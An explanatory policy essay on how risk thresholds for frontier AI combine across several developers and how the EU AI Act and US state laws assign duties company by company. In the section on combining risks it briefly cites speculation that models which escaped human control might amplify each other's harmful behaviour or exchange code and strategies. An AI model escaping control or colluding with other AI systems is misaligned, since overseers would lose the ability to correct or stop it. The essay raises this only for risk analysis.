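# Allocating safety obligations when several AI developers jointly exceed a risk threshold

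## What it means for developers to cross a risk threshold together

A risk threshold is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, above which an activity may not proceed without further safety measures. Regulators have long set such limits for aircraft, nuclear plants and rocket launches. In artificial intelligence, the idea concerns frontier developers, companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that build the most capable general-purpose models. It covers the most serious harms those models might cause, such as a biological weapons attack, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a loss of human control over the models.

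Developers' published risk thresholds apply only to their own models, but the public bears the combined risk from all developers. A joint excess occurs when several developers each stay within a limit but their combined risk exceeds it. It is then unclear who must do more, because no developer has broken the rule. The nearest precedents come from other areas of law, which have dealt with firms that dominate a market together, factories that pollute the same air, and banks that could fail at the same time.

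### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of threshold that appear in AI policy, and later work builds on these distinctions.

Risk thresholds are the most direct type of threshold because they combine a likelihood with a severity. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. For AI, Koessler and colleagues sketch a limit on how many percentage points a system may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

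A capability threshold is a stated model ability at which further safety measures become necessary. OpenAI's "High" level for cyber risk, for instance, covers a model that can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Ability is an imperfect proxy for risk, since harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can access it and how well society has prepared.

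A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a model or its developer falls under a rule, such as the EU AI Act's figure of 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations. More computation has tended to produce more capable models, which can do more harm, so compute is an indirect measure of the harm a regulator cares about. Its advantage is that a developer can measure it easily and forecast it before training begins.

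Koessler and colleagues proposed using compute as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look, and capability as the trigger for safety measures. Risk would be the ideal basis for the decision, but estimates of it were too unreliable in 2024. They therefore recommended setting a risk threshold, modeling the ways a capability could lead to harm, and placing the capability threshold at the level where the estimated risk would exceed the limit. Everyday decisions then rest mainly on tests of what a model can do.

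That compromise works tolerably for a single firm but less well for a group, because only risk can sensibly be combined across firms. Two chances of a catastrophe combine into a larger chance, but two models that each fall short of a dangerous ability do not add up to one model that has it, leaving aside cases where people use the two together.

Even a true risk threshold is incomplete until someone specifies what it covers. A limit per plant-year doesn't cap the number of plants, so the total tolerated risk grows with each new one. US launch regulators once applied a separate limit of 30 in a million to each of three hazards (explosive debris, toxic release and blast overpressure), then replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. This left the total tolerated risk about the same. However, the three hazards came from one launch, and one operator was responsible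 for all of them.

### Where practice stands in 2026

When Koessler and colleagues wrote, three frontier companies had published policies with capability thresholds. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with a published policy as of December 2025. Most of these commitments and policies remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of them into law, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

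The number of policies has grown faster than the number of risk thresholds in them. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that instead of limits on risk, developers still mostly use capability thresholds, which reflect the possibility of harm but often neglect what makes it more or less likely. One developer's framework defines severe harm as death or injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) still gave it 0% for quantifying risk tolerance, because the framework attached no probability to any particular risk.

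The published thresholds also do not match one another. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compared the cyber provisions of three companies. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on additional expected harm at severe scale, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, so the same model could cross OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's February 2026 policy contained no cyber threshold. The three policies therefore share no quantity that a regulator could add up to determine whether the companies had jointly exceeded a limit.

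Companies can also change what they must do when a model crosses a threshold. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of edits to safety frameworks, records one provider that replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for models at its high-risk level, provided the mitigations reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The provider disclosed the change in its own log. The edit was lawful and perhaps sensible, but it shows that "within the threshold" tells us little when each firm writes its own. Koessler and colleagues thought regulators were the most legitimate actors to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the case for that is stronger when the risk comes from several firms.

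### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total risk, and marginal risk is the difference between that total and a chosen baseline. If the yearly chance of some attack is 0.2% without a particular model and 0.3% with it, the absolute risk is 0.3% and the model's marginal risk is 0.1 percentage points.

Cyberattacks happened before language models existed, so it would be odd to hold a developer responsible for all of them rather than for the increase it causes. This marginal risk is also usually easier to measure than total risk, as Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, because catastrophes are too rare for a firm estimate of the total. Koessler and colleagues favour marginal risk wherever AI worsens an existing danger, provided the increase is measured in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse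 than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

The difficulty is that developers use different baselines. They compare their models with human performance, with the state of the world at an earlier date, with their own previous model or with a competitor's. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes developers as balancing a fixed historical standard against the risk that their model adds. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* sorts baselines by whether the world used for comparison already contains modern AI, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which kind they mean. The paper warns that under a post-AI baseline, each new model may look incrementally safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable, which is close to a definition of joint excess.

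*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could let overall risk grow exponentially. This would happen if each developer allowed itself to add a fixed percentage of the existing risk. Risk would grow more slowly if each added a fixed number of percentage points, but neither rule would stop the total from exceeding the limit. The warning applies most strongly to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer cannot withdraw them after release.

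There is still a serious argument for the post-AI baseline. If a new open model only repeats what people can already do cheaply with other tools, holding it back achieves little. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing new models against this baseline for that reason, though it concedes that most evaluations do not do so systematically. But the argument covers only the effect of one more release, and a regulator also needs to know whether the level of risk already reached is tolerable.

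### Three developers and a 1% limit

Suppose a regulator defines what counts as a catastrophe and sets the threshold at a 1.0% chance of one per year. Three developers, A, B and C, contribute yearly risks of 0.6%, 0.5% and 0.3%, each measured against a world without frontier AI. Suppose also that the risks are independent, meaning that a catastrophe caused by one developer's models doesn't change the chance of one caused by another's.

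The chance that a year passes safely is then the chance that A causes no catastrophe, multiplied by the same chance for B and for C. The combined risk is whatever remains:

1 − (0.994 × 0.995 × 0.997) ≈ 0.0139, or about 1.39%

Adding the developers' risks gives 1.4%, which is slightly too high because it double-counts years in which more than one developer would have caused the catastrophe. Risks can also have common causes, or one model can substitute for another, and either would change the total.

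| Developers counted | Combined yearly risk | Against the 1.0% limit |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.60% | Below |
| B alone | 0.50% | Below |
| C alone | 0.30% | Below |
| B and C | 0.80% | Below |
| A and C | 0.90% | Below |
| A and B | 1.10% | Above |
| A, B and C | 1.39% | Above |

No single developer exceeds the limit, but the three together do. The limit allows an average of one catastrophe every 100 years, and their combined risk averages one about every 72 years.

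The choice of baseline can change a regulator's decision. Suppose A released its models first, then B, then C. B would raise the total risk from 0.60% to 1.10%, and C would raise it to 1.39%. A regulator who considered only how much each newcomer added would see increases of about 0.5 and 0.3 percentage points, and would approve both. Ten developers at 0.6% each could pass the same test and together produce a yearly risk of about 5.8%. Williams and colleagues give a similar example for loss of control, in which one risky model carries a 1% chance of such an event and two could double it. They add that the gradual rise is more likely to go unnoticed if no regulator or other body monitors the total.

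Nobody can state the real figures to anywhere near a tenth of a percentage point. Koessler and colleagues point out that there are few past incidents to learn from, so estimates rely on modelling and expert judgement; that researchers poorly understand why AI systems fail; and that companies know what their models can do while governments hold the intelligence on who might attack. Companies also have an incentive to estimate risk as low once a threshold depends on their estimates. With several developers, the knowledge is even more scattered, because A does not ordinarily see B's internal estimate.

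Estimates of harm are uncertain even for cyber risk, where the evidence is comparatively good. To calculate expected harm, Anterola and colleagues multiply the yearly number of attempted attacks by the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage from a success, then subtract the harm that would have occurred without AI. For global cybercrime damage, they start from an estimate of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. This uncertainty is about harm that is already happening, before estimating what AI adds. They chose the other values in their cyber model as illustrative assumptions, and they found the evidence on biological weapons too limited to support a number.

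If the estimates for A, B and C were all wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the true combined risk could be as low as 0.5% or as high as 4.1%. The example therefore shows how developers can jointly exceed a threshold, but it is not evidence of whether real developers have done so. A working rule would have to account for ranges and disputed estimates.

### What the regulator has to decide

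The regulator must first decide whether to assess the firms as a group. If only each firm's own limit applies, A, B and C have done nothing wrong and no further action is needed. To assess them together, the regulator needs a reason to treat three separate companies as one source of risk and a rule for deciding which companies belong to the group. It is hard to decide whether to include C because A and B together exceed the threshold without it.

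The next decision is how to divide the risk among the developers. Dividing it in proportion to their individual figures assigns about 43% to A, 36% to B and 21% to C. If C shut down, the total would still exceed the limit, at 1.10%, whereas if either A or B shut down, it would fall below the limit. One can argue from this that C bears no responsibility for the excess, or that it bears its fair share like the others, and the figures alone are not enough to decide between these views.

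The regulator could then assign duties in any of three ways that would bring the group within the limit. It could order every firm to cut its risk by 0.14 percentage points, which would be just enough, but would cut C's risk by nearly half and A's by less than a quarter. It could order every firm to cut its risk by the same proportion, roughly 29%. Or it could require only A to cut its risk, from 0.6% to 0.2%, which might be the cheapest option if A has easy improvements left to make, but would look unfair if A is already the most careful of the three.

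Last, the regulator has to decide what to do about causes of risk that the developers share. Suppose all three rely on the same outside tool to detect misuse. A flaw in that tool could weaken the safeguards of A, B and C at once, and the 1.39% would then be wrong because it assumes independence. Separate orders to the three firms might not cover the company that makes the tool.

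## How the risks of several developers combine

The combined risk for A, B and C is 1.39% if their risks are independent. Independence is a fair starting assumption for some accidents but a poor one for misuse, because someone who wants to misuse a model can choose which one to use. How the risks combine affects both the total and which firms can reduce it.

### Independent accidents

Suppose there are n developers with yearly risks p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ. If the risks are independent, the chance R of at least one catastrophe in a year is:

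R = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

When any one firm reduces its risk, R falls by nearly the same amount. If A cuts its risk by 0.1 percentage points, the cut makes a difference only in the 99.2% of years when neither B nor C would have caused a catastrophe, so R falls by about 0.099 points. The same cut by B or C would lower R by about as much, so a regulator could choose between the firms on grounds of cost or fairness. The effect is weaker if the other firms are very dangerous. If B and C each carried a 30% risk, only 49% of years would be free of a catastrophe from either, and A's cut would lower R by only about half as much.

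This formula might apply to loss of control over a model. Williams and colleagues give the example of two models with a 1% chance each, which combine to 1.99%. They suspect the real figure could be higher, because models that escaped control might amplify each other's harmful behaviour or exchange code and strategies. If instead A, B and C shared a common cause of failure, they would tend to fail in the same years. R would then drop towards 0.6%, the largest of their three figures, though the harm in those years might be far greater.

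### Interchangeable models

Now suppose that the three models have the same dangerous ability and differ only in how well their safeguards stop people from using it. Suppose also that attackers know which model has the weakest safeguards and can switch to it freely. The figures of 0.6%, 0.5% and 0.3% then describe the yearly risk if each model were the only one available. With all three available, every attacker uses A's model, and the combined risk is simply the largest figure:

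R = max(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ) = 0.6%

Adding the figures would count the same attackers three times. As long as extra models don't attract extra attackers, the combined risk in this case equals the largest single figure, so developers who are each below the limit can't jointly exceed it.

However, it is much harder for one firm to reduce the risk. If A improves from 0.6% to 0.5%, R falls by the same amount. Attackers can then do just as well with B's model, so further cuts by A don't lower R unless B also improves. To bring R down to 0.3%, both A and B have to reach C's level, and to go any lower all three have to improve. C could eliminate its own risk without making the public any safer if A and B stayed the same. If the model with the weakest safeguards is an open-weight model already in circulation, the other developers cannot lower R.

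Economists call this the weakest-link case, after Jack Hirshleifer's 1983 analysis of public goods, which benefit a whole community no matter who pays for them. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1985) gives the formula as X = min(xᵢ), where the amount X available to everyone equals the smallest contribution xᵢ by any member. The formula for developers uses a maximum instead of a minimum because it measures risk rather than protection.

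Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the idea to computer systems whose reliability depends on several people's work, and compares them to a city wall. It calls the case "total effort" if the wall's strength depends on the sum of the builders' efforts, and "weakest link" if the wall varies in height and attackers come over at the lowest point. When the risks are small, independent accidents resemble total effort because R is close to the sum of the individual risks.

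In Varian's model, each agent benefits if the system works and bears a fixed cost per unit of effort. If agents consider only their own gain and reliability depends on their total effort, the agent with the highest ratio of benefit to cost makes all the effort and the rest free-ride. If reliability depends on the weakest link, the agent with the lowest ratio sets the level of effort for everyone, because nobody gains by exceeding it. Adding agents tends to lower the lowest ratio and raise the highest, so Varian finds that larger groups tend to make weakest-link systems less reliable and total-effort systems more reliable. By analogy, each new developer of an interchangeable model is another possible weak link.

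The best arrangement for society also differs between the two cases. With total effort, the agent with the lowest cost should do all the work, while with a weakest link, everyone should make the same effort because anything above the lowest contribution is wasted. The first result depends on Varian's assumption that each further unit of effort costs the same. If that cost rose with effort, several agents would share the work. Varian also assumes that agents bear some of the loss when the system fails, whereas most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people outside the firms. Developers left to themselves might therefore do less than his model predicts.

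In the weakest-link case, if agents choose at the same time, many outcomes are stable, including one in which nobody makes any effort, because no agent can improve matters alone. Varian suggests that a legal standard of care can help by giving everyone the same level to aim for. Some evidence suggests that people cope reasonably well even without one. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found that free riding was lowest in the weakest-link case, as theory predicts. But their participants moved in turn, which removes the poor outcomes in Varian's model. AI developers often can't see how good their rivals' safeguards are, so the experiments are weak evidence that developers would settle on a high standard by themselves.

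### When attackers cannot switch freely

Real misuse probably lies somewhere between the weakest-link case and one in which every firm's safeguards count. The difference matters because some developers reserve the right to lower their safeguards if a rival's are weaker, on the grounds that this would add little risk. Williams and colleagues list three conditions that would have to hold for the total risk of misuse to stay the same, assuming the two models are equally capable:

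- **Awareness.** Attackers must know about the rival's riskier model. Williams and colleagues call this questionable, because information about a model's dangerous abilities may not be public. An attacker might choose a famous model over a more capable one.
- **Low switching costs.** Attackers must be able to move to the rival's model with little friction. This is also questionable in their judgement. Switching is probably easy in most cases, but moving from a closed model to an open one can require computing power and technical work.
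- **No complementarities.** Using both models must give attackers no additional benefit. They consider this unlikely.

Models with different strengths can do more harm together than any one of them could alone, so separate assessments may understate the total.

These judgements rest on reasoning about attackers, without data on their behaviour. A well-informed and determined group is more likely than an amateur to find the weakest model, so the weakest-link formula may fit the most dangerous attackers best.

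The value of C's safeguards depends on how many attackers switch models. Suppose, in the example, that a third of attackers use each model and none switch. The combined risk is then the average of the three figures, about 0.47%. If C weakened its safeguards to A's level, the risk would rise by 0.1 percentage points, whereas with free switching it would stay at 0.6%. If half of the attackers switched freely and half never did, C's decision would add 0.05 points. C's safeguards would therefore still prevent half as much risk as they would if nobody switched, and A would still have a reason to improve beyond B's level.

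### Harm that grows with the number of users

Some harms depend mainly on how many people use a model. Williams and colleagues give the examples of bad health advice and damage to users' mental health. They think that structural risks, which arise when AI changes the systems and incentives around it, might also grow with the number of deployments. If developer i has nᵢ users and causes hᵢ serious harms per user each year, the expected total H is:

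H = n₁h₁ + n₂h₂ + … + nₙhₙ

The figures below are invented to show how this works.

| Developer | Users (millions) | Serious harms per million users | Serious harms per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| B | 50 | 4 | 200 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Total | 160 | | 500 |

If a regulator set the limit at 400 harms a year, the three firms together would exceed it even though each firm alone would be below it. A common standard of at most four harms per million users would affect only C and reduce the total to 440. If A halved its rate instead, the total would fall to 400. A already causes the fewest harms per user, but it can reduce the total the most because of its size.

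The total can also rise without any model becoming less safe. If every firm doubled its users, there would be 1,000 harms a year. If a million people moved from A to C, perhaps because new safeguards made A's product more annoying to use, the total would rise by eight. The argument for matching a rival's weaker safeguards fails most clearly here. If A lowered its safeguards to C's level, A's users would suffer 1,000 harms a year instead of 200, and C's model would do nothing to offset the increase.

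### The choice of baseline

A developer's marginal risk depends on what the comparison world contains. For a group of developers, it matters most whether that world already includes the other members' models. The table below gives the figures for A, B and C with and without those models, in percentage points, using the original 0.6%, 0.5% and 0.3%.

| How risks combine | Comparison world | A adds | B adds | C adds | Sum | Actual combined risk |
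|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | No frontier AI | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.40 | 1.39 |
| Independent | The other two models exist | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Interchangeable | No frontier AI | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.40 | 0.60 |
| Interchangeable | The other two models exist | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

(Sums use unrounded figures.)

The choice of baseline makes almost no difference when the risks are independent. When the models are interchangeable, adding up their risks relative to a world without frontier AI gives more than twice the true total, while adding up their risks relative to their rivals leaves out most of it. B and C could both truthfully report that they add no risk. If all three models carried a risk of 1.2%, every firm could report that it adds none while the public faced a risk above the limit. No sum of individual reports gives the right total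 in this case, so a regulator would have to estimate the risk from all the models together, relative to a world with none of them.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes the drawbacks of the two main ways to choose that comparison world. A fixed historical baseline, such as the state of the world in 2023, is clear and consistent, but it would attribute to developers the changes in threats that AI did not cause. The Forum adds that a fixed baseline could handicap a careful developer if others proceed with weaker safeguards. Updating the baseline as new models appear allows the gradual build-up described earlier, which the Forum calls "risk creep". An irresponsible developer could also shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a risky model.

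Developers did not agree on a baseline when the Forum surveyed them in June 2025. Under a policy it has since replaced, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assessed a model's risk without safeguards. Meta considered whether a model enabled outcomes that people could not achieve with existing tools, including other frontier models. The same model could therefore look dangerous under one policy and harmless under the other.

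Other industries use relative standards too, but rarely in this way. Williams and colleagues mention GAMAB (from the French for "globally at least as good"), a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must not be more dangerous than the current state of the art. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The closest parallel they offer is research on dangerous viruses, where one more laboratory may add little risk if several already work with the same virus. But those laboratories operate under strict oversight. GAMAB would not prevent developers from jointly exceeding a risk threshold either, since each new system could match the best existing one while the number of systems kept growing.

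### How US launch regulators combined three limits

The launch limits mentioned earlier were set by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial space launches in the United States. They cap expected casualties, the average number of people a launch would injure or kill if it were repeated many times. The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced the three separate limits of 30 per million with a combined limit of 100 per million.

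The combined limit lets an operator reduce whichever hazard is easiest to reduce. Under the old rule, a launch with 40 expected casualties per million from debris and none from the other hazards needed a waiver, whereas one with 29 from each of the three hazards, or 87 in total, did not. Under the new rule, both are acceptable. The three risks can easily be added because the FAA measures them all in casualties. Expected casualties also add exactly whether or not the hazards are independent, which is not true of the chance of at least one accident.

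The new limit was based largely on experience. After more than 5,000 launches under the old standard, the US Air Force concluded in 2010 that it could move to a combined limit of 100 per million without harming public safety. NASA adopted the same figure that year. The FAA also worried that its stricter rule was an obstacle to commercial flights to the International Space Station. AI regulators have no comparable record on which to base a limit.

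ACTA, a company that commented on the rule, objected that the FAA wrote the limit to one significant figure, so an estimate of up to 149 per million rounds down to 100 and passes. ACTA argued that this effectively raised the limit to 50% above Air Force and NASA practice. The FAA replied that the estimates were too uncertain for the difference to be meaningful. Even for the Delta II, a rocket with nine failures in 227 launches, valid methods gave failure probabilities ranging from less than 2% to more than 4%. The estimates were imprecise, as the FAA said, but rounding in the operator's favour still increased the risk that the rule would accept. Estimates for AI are far less certain, so it would matter more whether a rule resolves uncertainty in the developers' favour or the public's.

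The FAA also had to decide which activities should share a limit. It set separate limits for launch and reentry on orbital missions because it regards them as separate events. It kept one limit for an entire suborbital flight because reentry is physically inevitable after launch and nothing intervenes. A regulator that applied this reasoning to AI might set one limit for all the harms a single model could cause, but it would probably keep separate limits for developers that make separate release decisions.

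The combined launch limit was still in force in August 2026, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety criteria*. It applies to each launch and does not cap the number of launches or the total risk from all operators. According to *Cleared For Takeoff* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley Rein, the White House wants the country to have capacity for 1,000 launches and reentries a year by 2030. If each one reached its risk limit, the public could expect about one casualty every ten years, even though every operator complied.

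### Where a common minimum fits and where the burden can be divided

A single model may be prone to accidents, open to misuse and used by millions of people, so a regulator may need different kinds of duty for different risks from the same firm. The last column of the table below applies Varian's results and the formulas above to AI developers by analogy.

| Pattern | Combined risk | Effect of one firm's improvement | Suitable form of duty |
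|---|---|---|---|
| Independent accidents | 1 minus the product of all (1 − pᵢ) | Nearly the full amount of the cut, whichever firm makes it | Room to divide the burden |
| Fully interchangeable models | The largest pᵢ | None, unless that firm alone has the weakest safeguards | Common minimum for every firm |
| Partly interchangeable models | Between the average pᵢ, weighted by each model's share of attackers, and the largest | Depends on how many attackers stay with that firm's model | Common minimum, with some value in going further |
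| Harm that grows with users | Sum of users × harm per user | Proportional to the firm's number of users | Room to divide the burden, with most to gain from firms that have many users |
| Models more harmful together | Higher than separate assessments suggest | Depends on the models involved | Unclear until someone assesses the models together |

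## How AI laws assign safety duties today

The European Union and several US states now regulate the most capable AI models, but their laws apply cut-offs to one model or one company at a time. None of the laws examined below adds up the risks of independent developers or treats them as a group. The cut-offs are based on training computation, revenue and numbers of users, which a regulator can check more easily than risk. A, B and C could therefore owe quite different duties for reasons unrelated to their risks of 0.6%, 0.5% and 0.3%.

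### The EU AI Act's two tiers

The EU AI Act sets two tiers of duties for providers of general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A provider is a company that develops or commissions such a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires every provider to document how it trained and tested the model, give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its limits, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model is in the upper tier.

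The upper tier covers models "with systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A provider can contest this presumption by showing that its model's capabilities pose no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

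Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria the Commission must consider when it designates a model below the cut-off. They include the number of parameters, the training data, the computation used, the kinds of input and output, results on capability tests and the number of users. The Act presumes a large market impact once a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Recital 111 calls for an overall assessment of these criteria, but the Commission has stated in guidance on AI agents that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

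*Article 55* of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives providers in the upper tier four further duties. They must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level; track and report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change these duties.

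The Act classifies individual models as posing systemic risk and assigns duties to individual providers, although the word "systemic" might suggest an industry-wide assessment. Under the definition in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a systemic risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale across the value chain. These articles do not require a provider to count its rivals' risk, or the Commission to add up the providers' assessments. One could still argue that a provider should consider what its own model and its rivals' models do together, because the definition refers to "models" in the plural.

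The definition of high-impact capabilities does depend on rivals' models, since it covers capabilities that match or exceed those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". Suppose A's model is among the best when A releases it, and B then releases a far better one. A's model is as dangerous as before, but it no longer matches the most advanced models. The computation presumption still keeps it in the upper tier, although A can now argue that it no longer belongs there. The Commission must also amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. If it raised the computation cut-off as models grew, some models would drop out of the tier without any fall in total risk.

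### The Code of Practice

Providers can use the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. The Code's safety chapter requires each signatory to define levels of systemic risk in a written framework and explain which levels it will accept. Signatories therefore still choose their own limits, and the mismatch between their thresholds remains.

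The Code allows small and medium-sized companies, and slightly larger ones, to comply in simpler ways, and may exempt them from some reporting. These allowances are based on the companies' limited resources, regardless of how much risk they pose.

A second concession depends on other developers' models. The Code's security commitment, which is meant to stop thieves and insiders from taking a model, exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model whose parameters are free to download. A thief gains little from stealing a model worse than one already available. Another company's open release can therefore remove one of C's duties. The exemption applies the post-AI baseline narrowly, to theft, where it works best. C would still have to assess and reduce the other risks its model poses.

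The third concession applies to models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been assessed. A signatory can release such a model without independent external evaluators, provided it knows enough about the reference model to make the comparison. This saves effort when a company makes a small update to its own product. However, the comparison doesn't account for there now being two such models in use instead of one. The GAMAB principle for transport has the same weakness.

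### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU figure. The count includes later fine-tuning. The law calls such a company a frontier developer, and a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

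California requires every frontier developer to publish a basic transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarize their risk assessments, and tell the state about the risks of models they use internally. The framework must describe the developer's thresholds, but the developer chooses them. The state can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million for each violation, including failure to follow its own framework.

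The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers incidents in which a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

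The "single incident" condition excludes harms that build up across millions of users, however large the total. The definition also attaches no probability to the risk, so it sets no limit that several developers could jointly exceed. But two developers could both be responsible for one disaster, because each need only contribute materially to it.

SB 53 also addresses the choice of baseline by excluding information that people can already find in a similar form, but only if the source isn't a foundation model (the kind of broadly trained model on which frontier systems are based). A developer can therefore claim that its model adds nothing because the same information is in a textbook, but not because a rival's chatbot provides it. At least for dangerous information, this rule prevents the "no added risk" reports that B and C could truthfully file under a post-AI baseline.

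New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 defined large developers by how much they spent on computation, and barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed this ban and brought the law close to SB 53, with the same computation and revenue cut-offs. But developers must report an incident within 72 hours in New York, compared with 15 days in California unless people are in imminent danger.

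Illinois has taken a similar path with SB 315. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) presents the three states' measures as a consensus with common requirements and proposes them as the foundation for a federal law. Its list of provisions for that law includes published frameworks, incident reports and yearly independent audits for large frontier developers. Every item on the list is a duty of an individual company. This suggests that Illinois has no joint test either, but a company's summary is weaker evidence than a statute. On audits, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025) noted that Illinois and New York were both considering bills with annual third-party audits, though the final New York law does not require one.

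| | EU AI Act, upper tier | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit the law tests | Each model | Each company, if it trains a frontier model | Each company, if it trains a frontier model |
| Computation cut-off | 10<sup>25</sup> operations (presumption) | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
| Company cut-off | None | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties |
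| Can an authority add a model below the cut-off? | Yes, by Commission decision | No | No |
| Main duties | Evaluate the model, mitigate systemic risk, report incidents, secure the model | Publish and follow a framework, summarize risk assessments, report incidents | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents |
| Outside checks | External evaluators under the Code, with exceptions | No compulsory audit, but large developers disclose their use of outside evaluators | No compulsory audit |
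| Start of duties | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Adds up independent developers' risks | No | No | No |

### How A, B and C would fare

The three developers' sizes below are invented. B is a young company with a very capable model and few customers, while C is an established software company with a smaller model.

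| Developer | Yearly risk | Training operations | Yearly revenue | Under the EU AI Act | Under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6% | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | $20 billion | Upper tier | Large frontier developer |
| B | 0.5% | 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | $300 million | Upper tier | Frontier developer |
| C | 0.3% | 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | $2 billion | Upper tier | No duties |

The EU would give all three developers the same basic duties. California would put its full set of duties on A, a short list on B and none on C, even though B's risk is nearly as high as A's. Neither regulator would learn from these rules that the combined risk is 1.39%, and the rules wouldn't require anyone to remove the 0.39 percentage points above the threshold.

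SB 53 groups companies only when one owns or controls another. If A bought B, California would count their revenue together, and B would immediately become a large frontier developer even though the combined risk had not changed. Grouping companies by ownership is a sensible way to stop a company from splitting itself up to avoid the law, but it leaves out independent firms that are dangerous together.

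The Commission might already have the power to act on a joint excess. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can ask a provider to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk at EU level. It can also ask the provider to restrict or withdraw the model. The Commission could argue that a model with a 0.5% risk is a serious concern because two others already exist. B would reply that it has met its own duties and that the Act doesn't address combined risk. The wording leaves some room for the Commission's argument but gives no method for choosing between A, B and C.

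Starting in 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report that combines and anonymizes information about the critical safety incidents that developers and the public have reported. The report could reveal a pattern across companies that no single company would notice. But catastrophes are rare, so a year without incidents is weak evidence of safety.

### Whether to regulate models or companies

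The laws differ partly because legislators disagree about what should trigger a duty. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an earlier safety bill with cut-offs for computation and training cost. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, more specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of academics for advice, which led to the report by Bommasani and colleagues.

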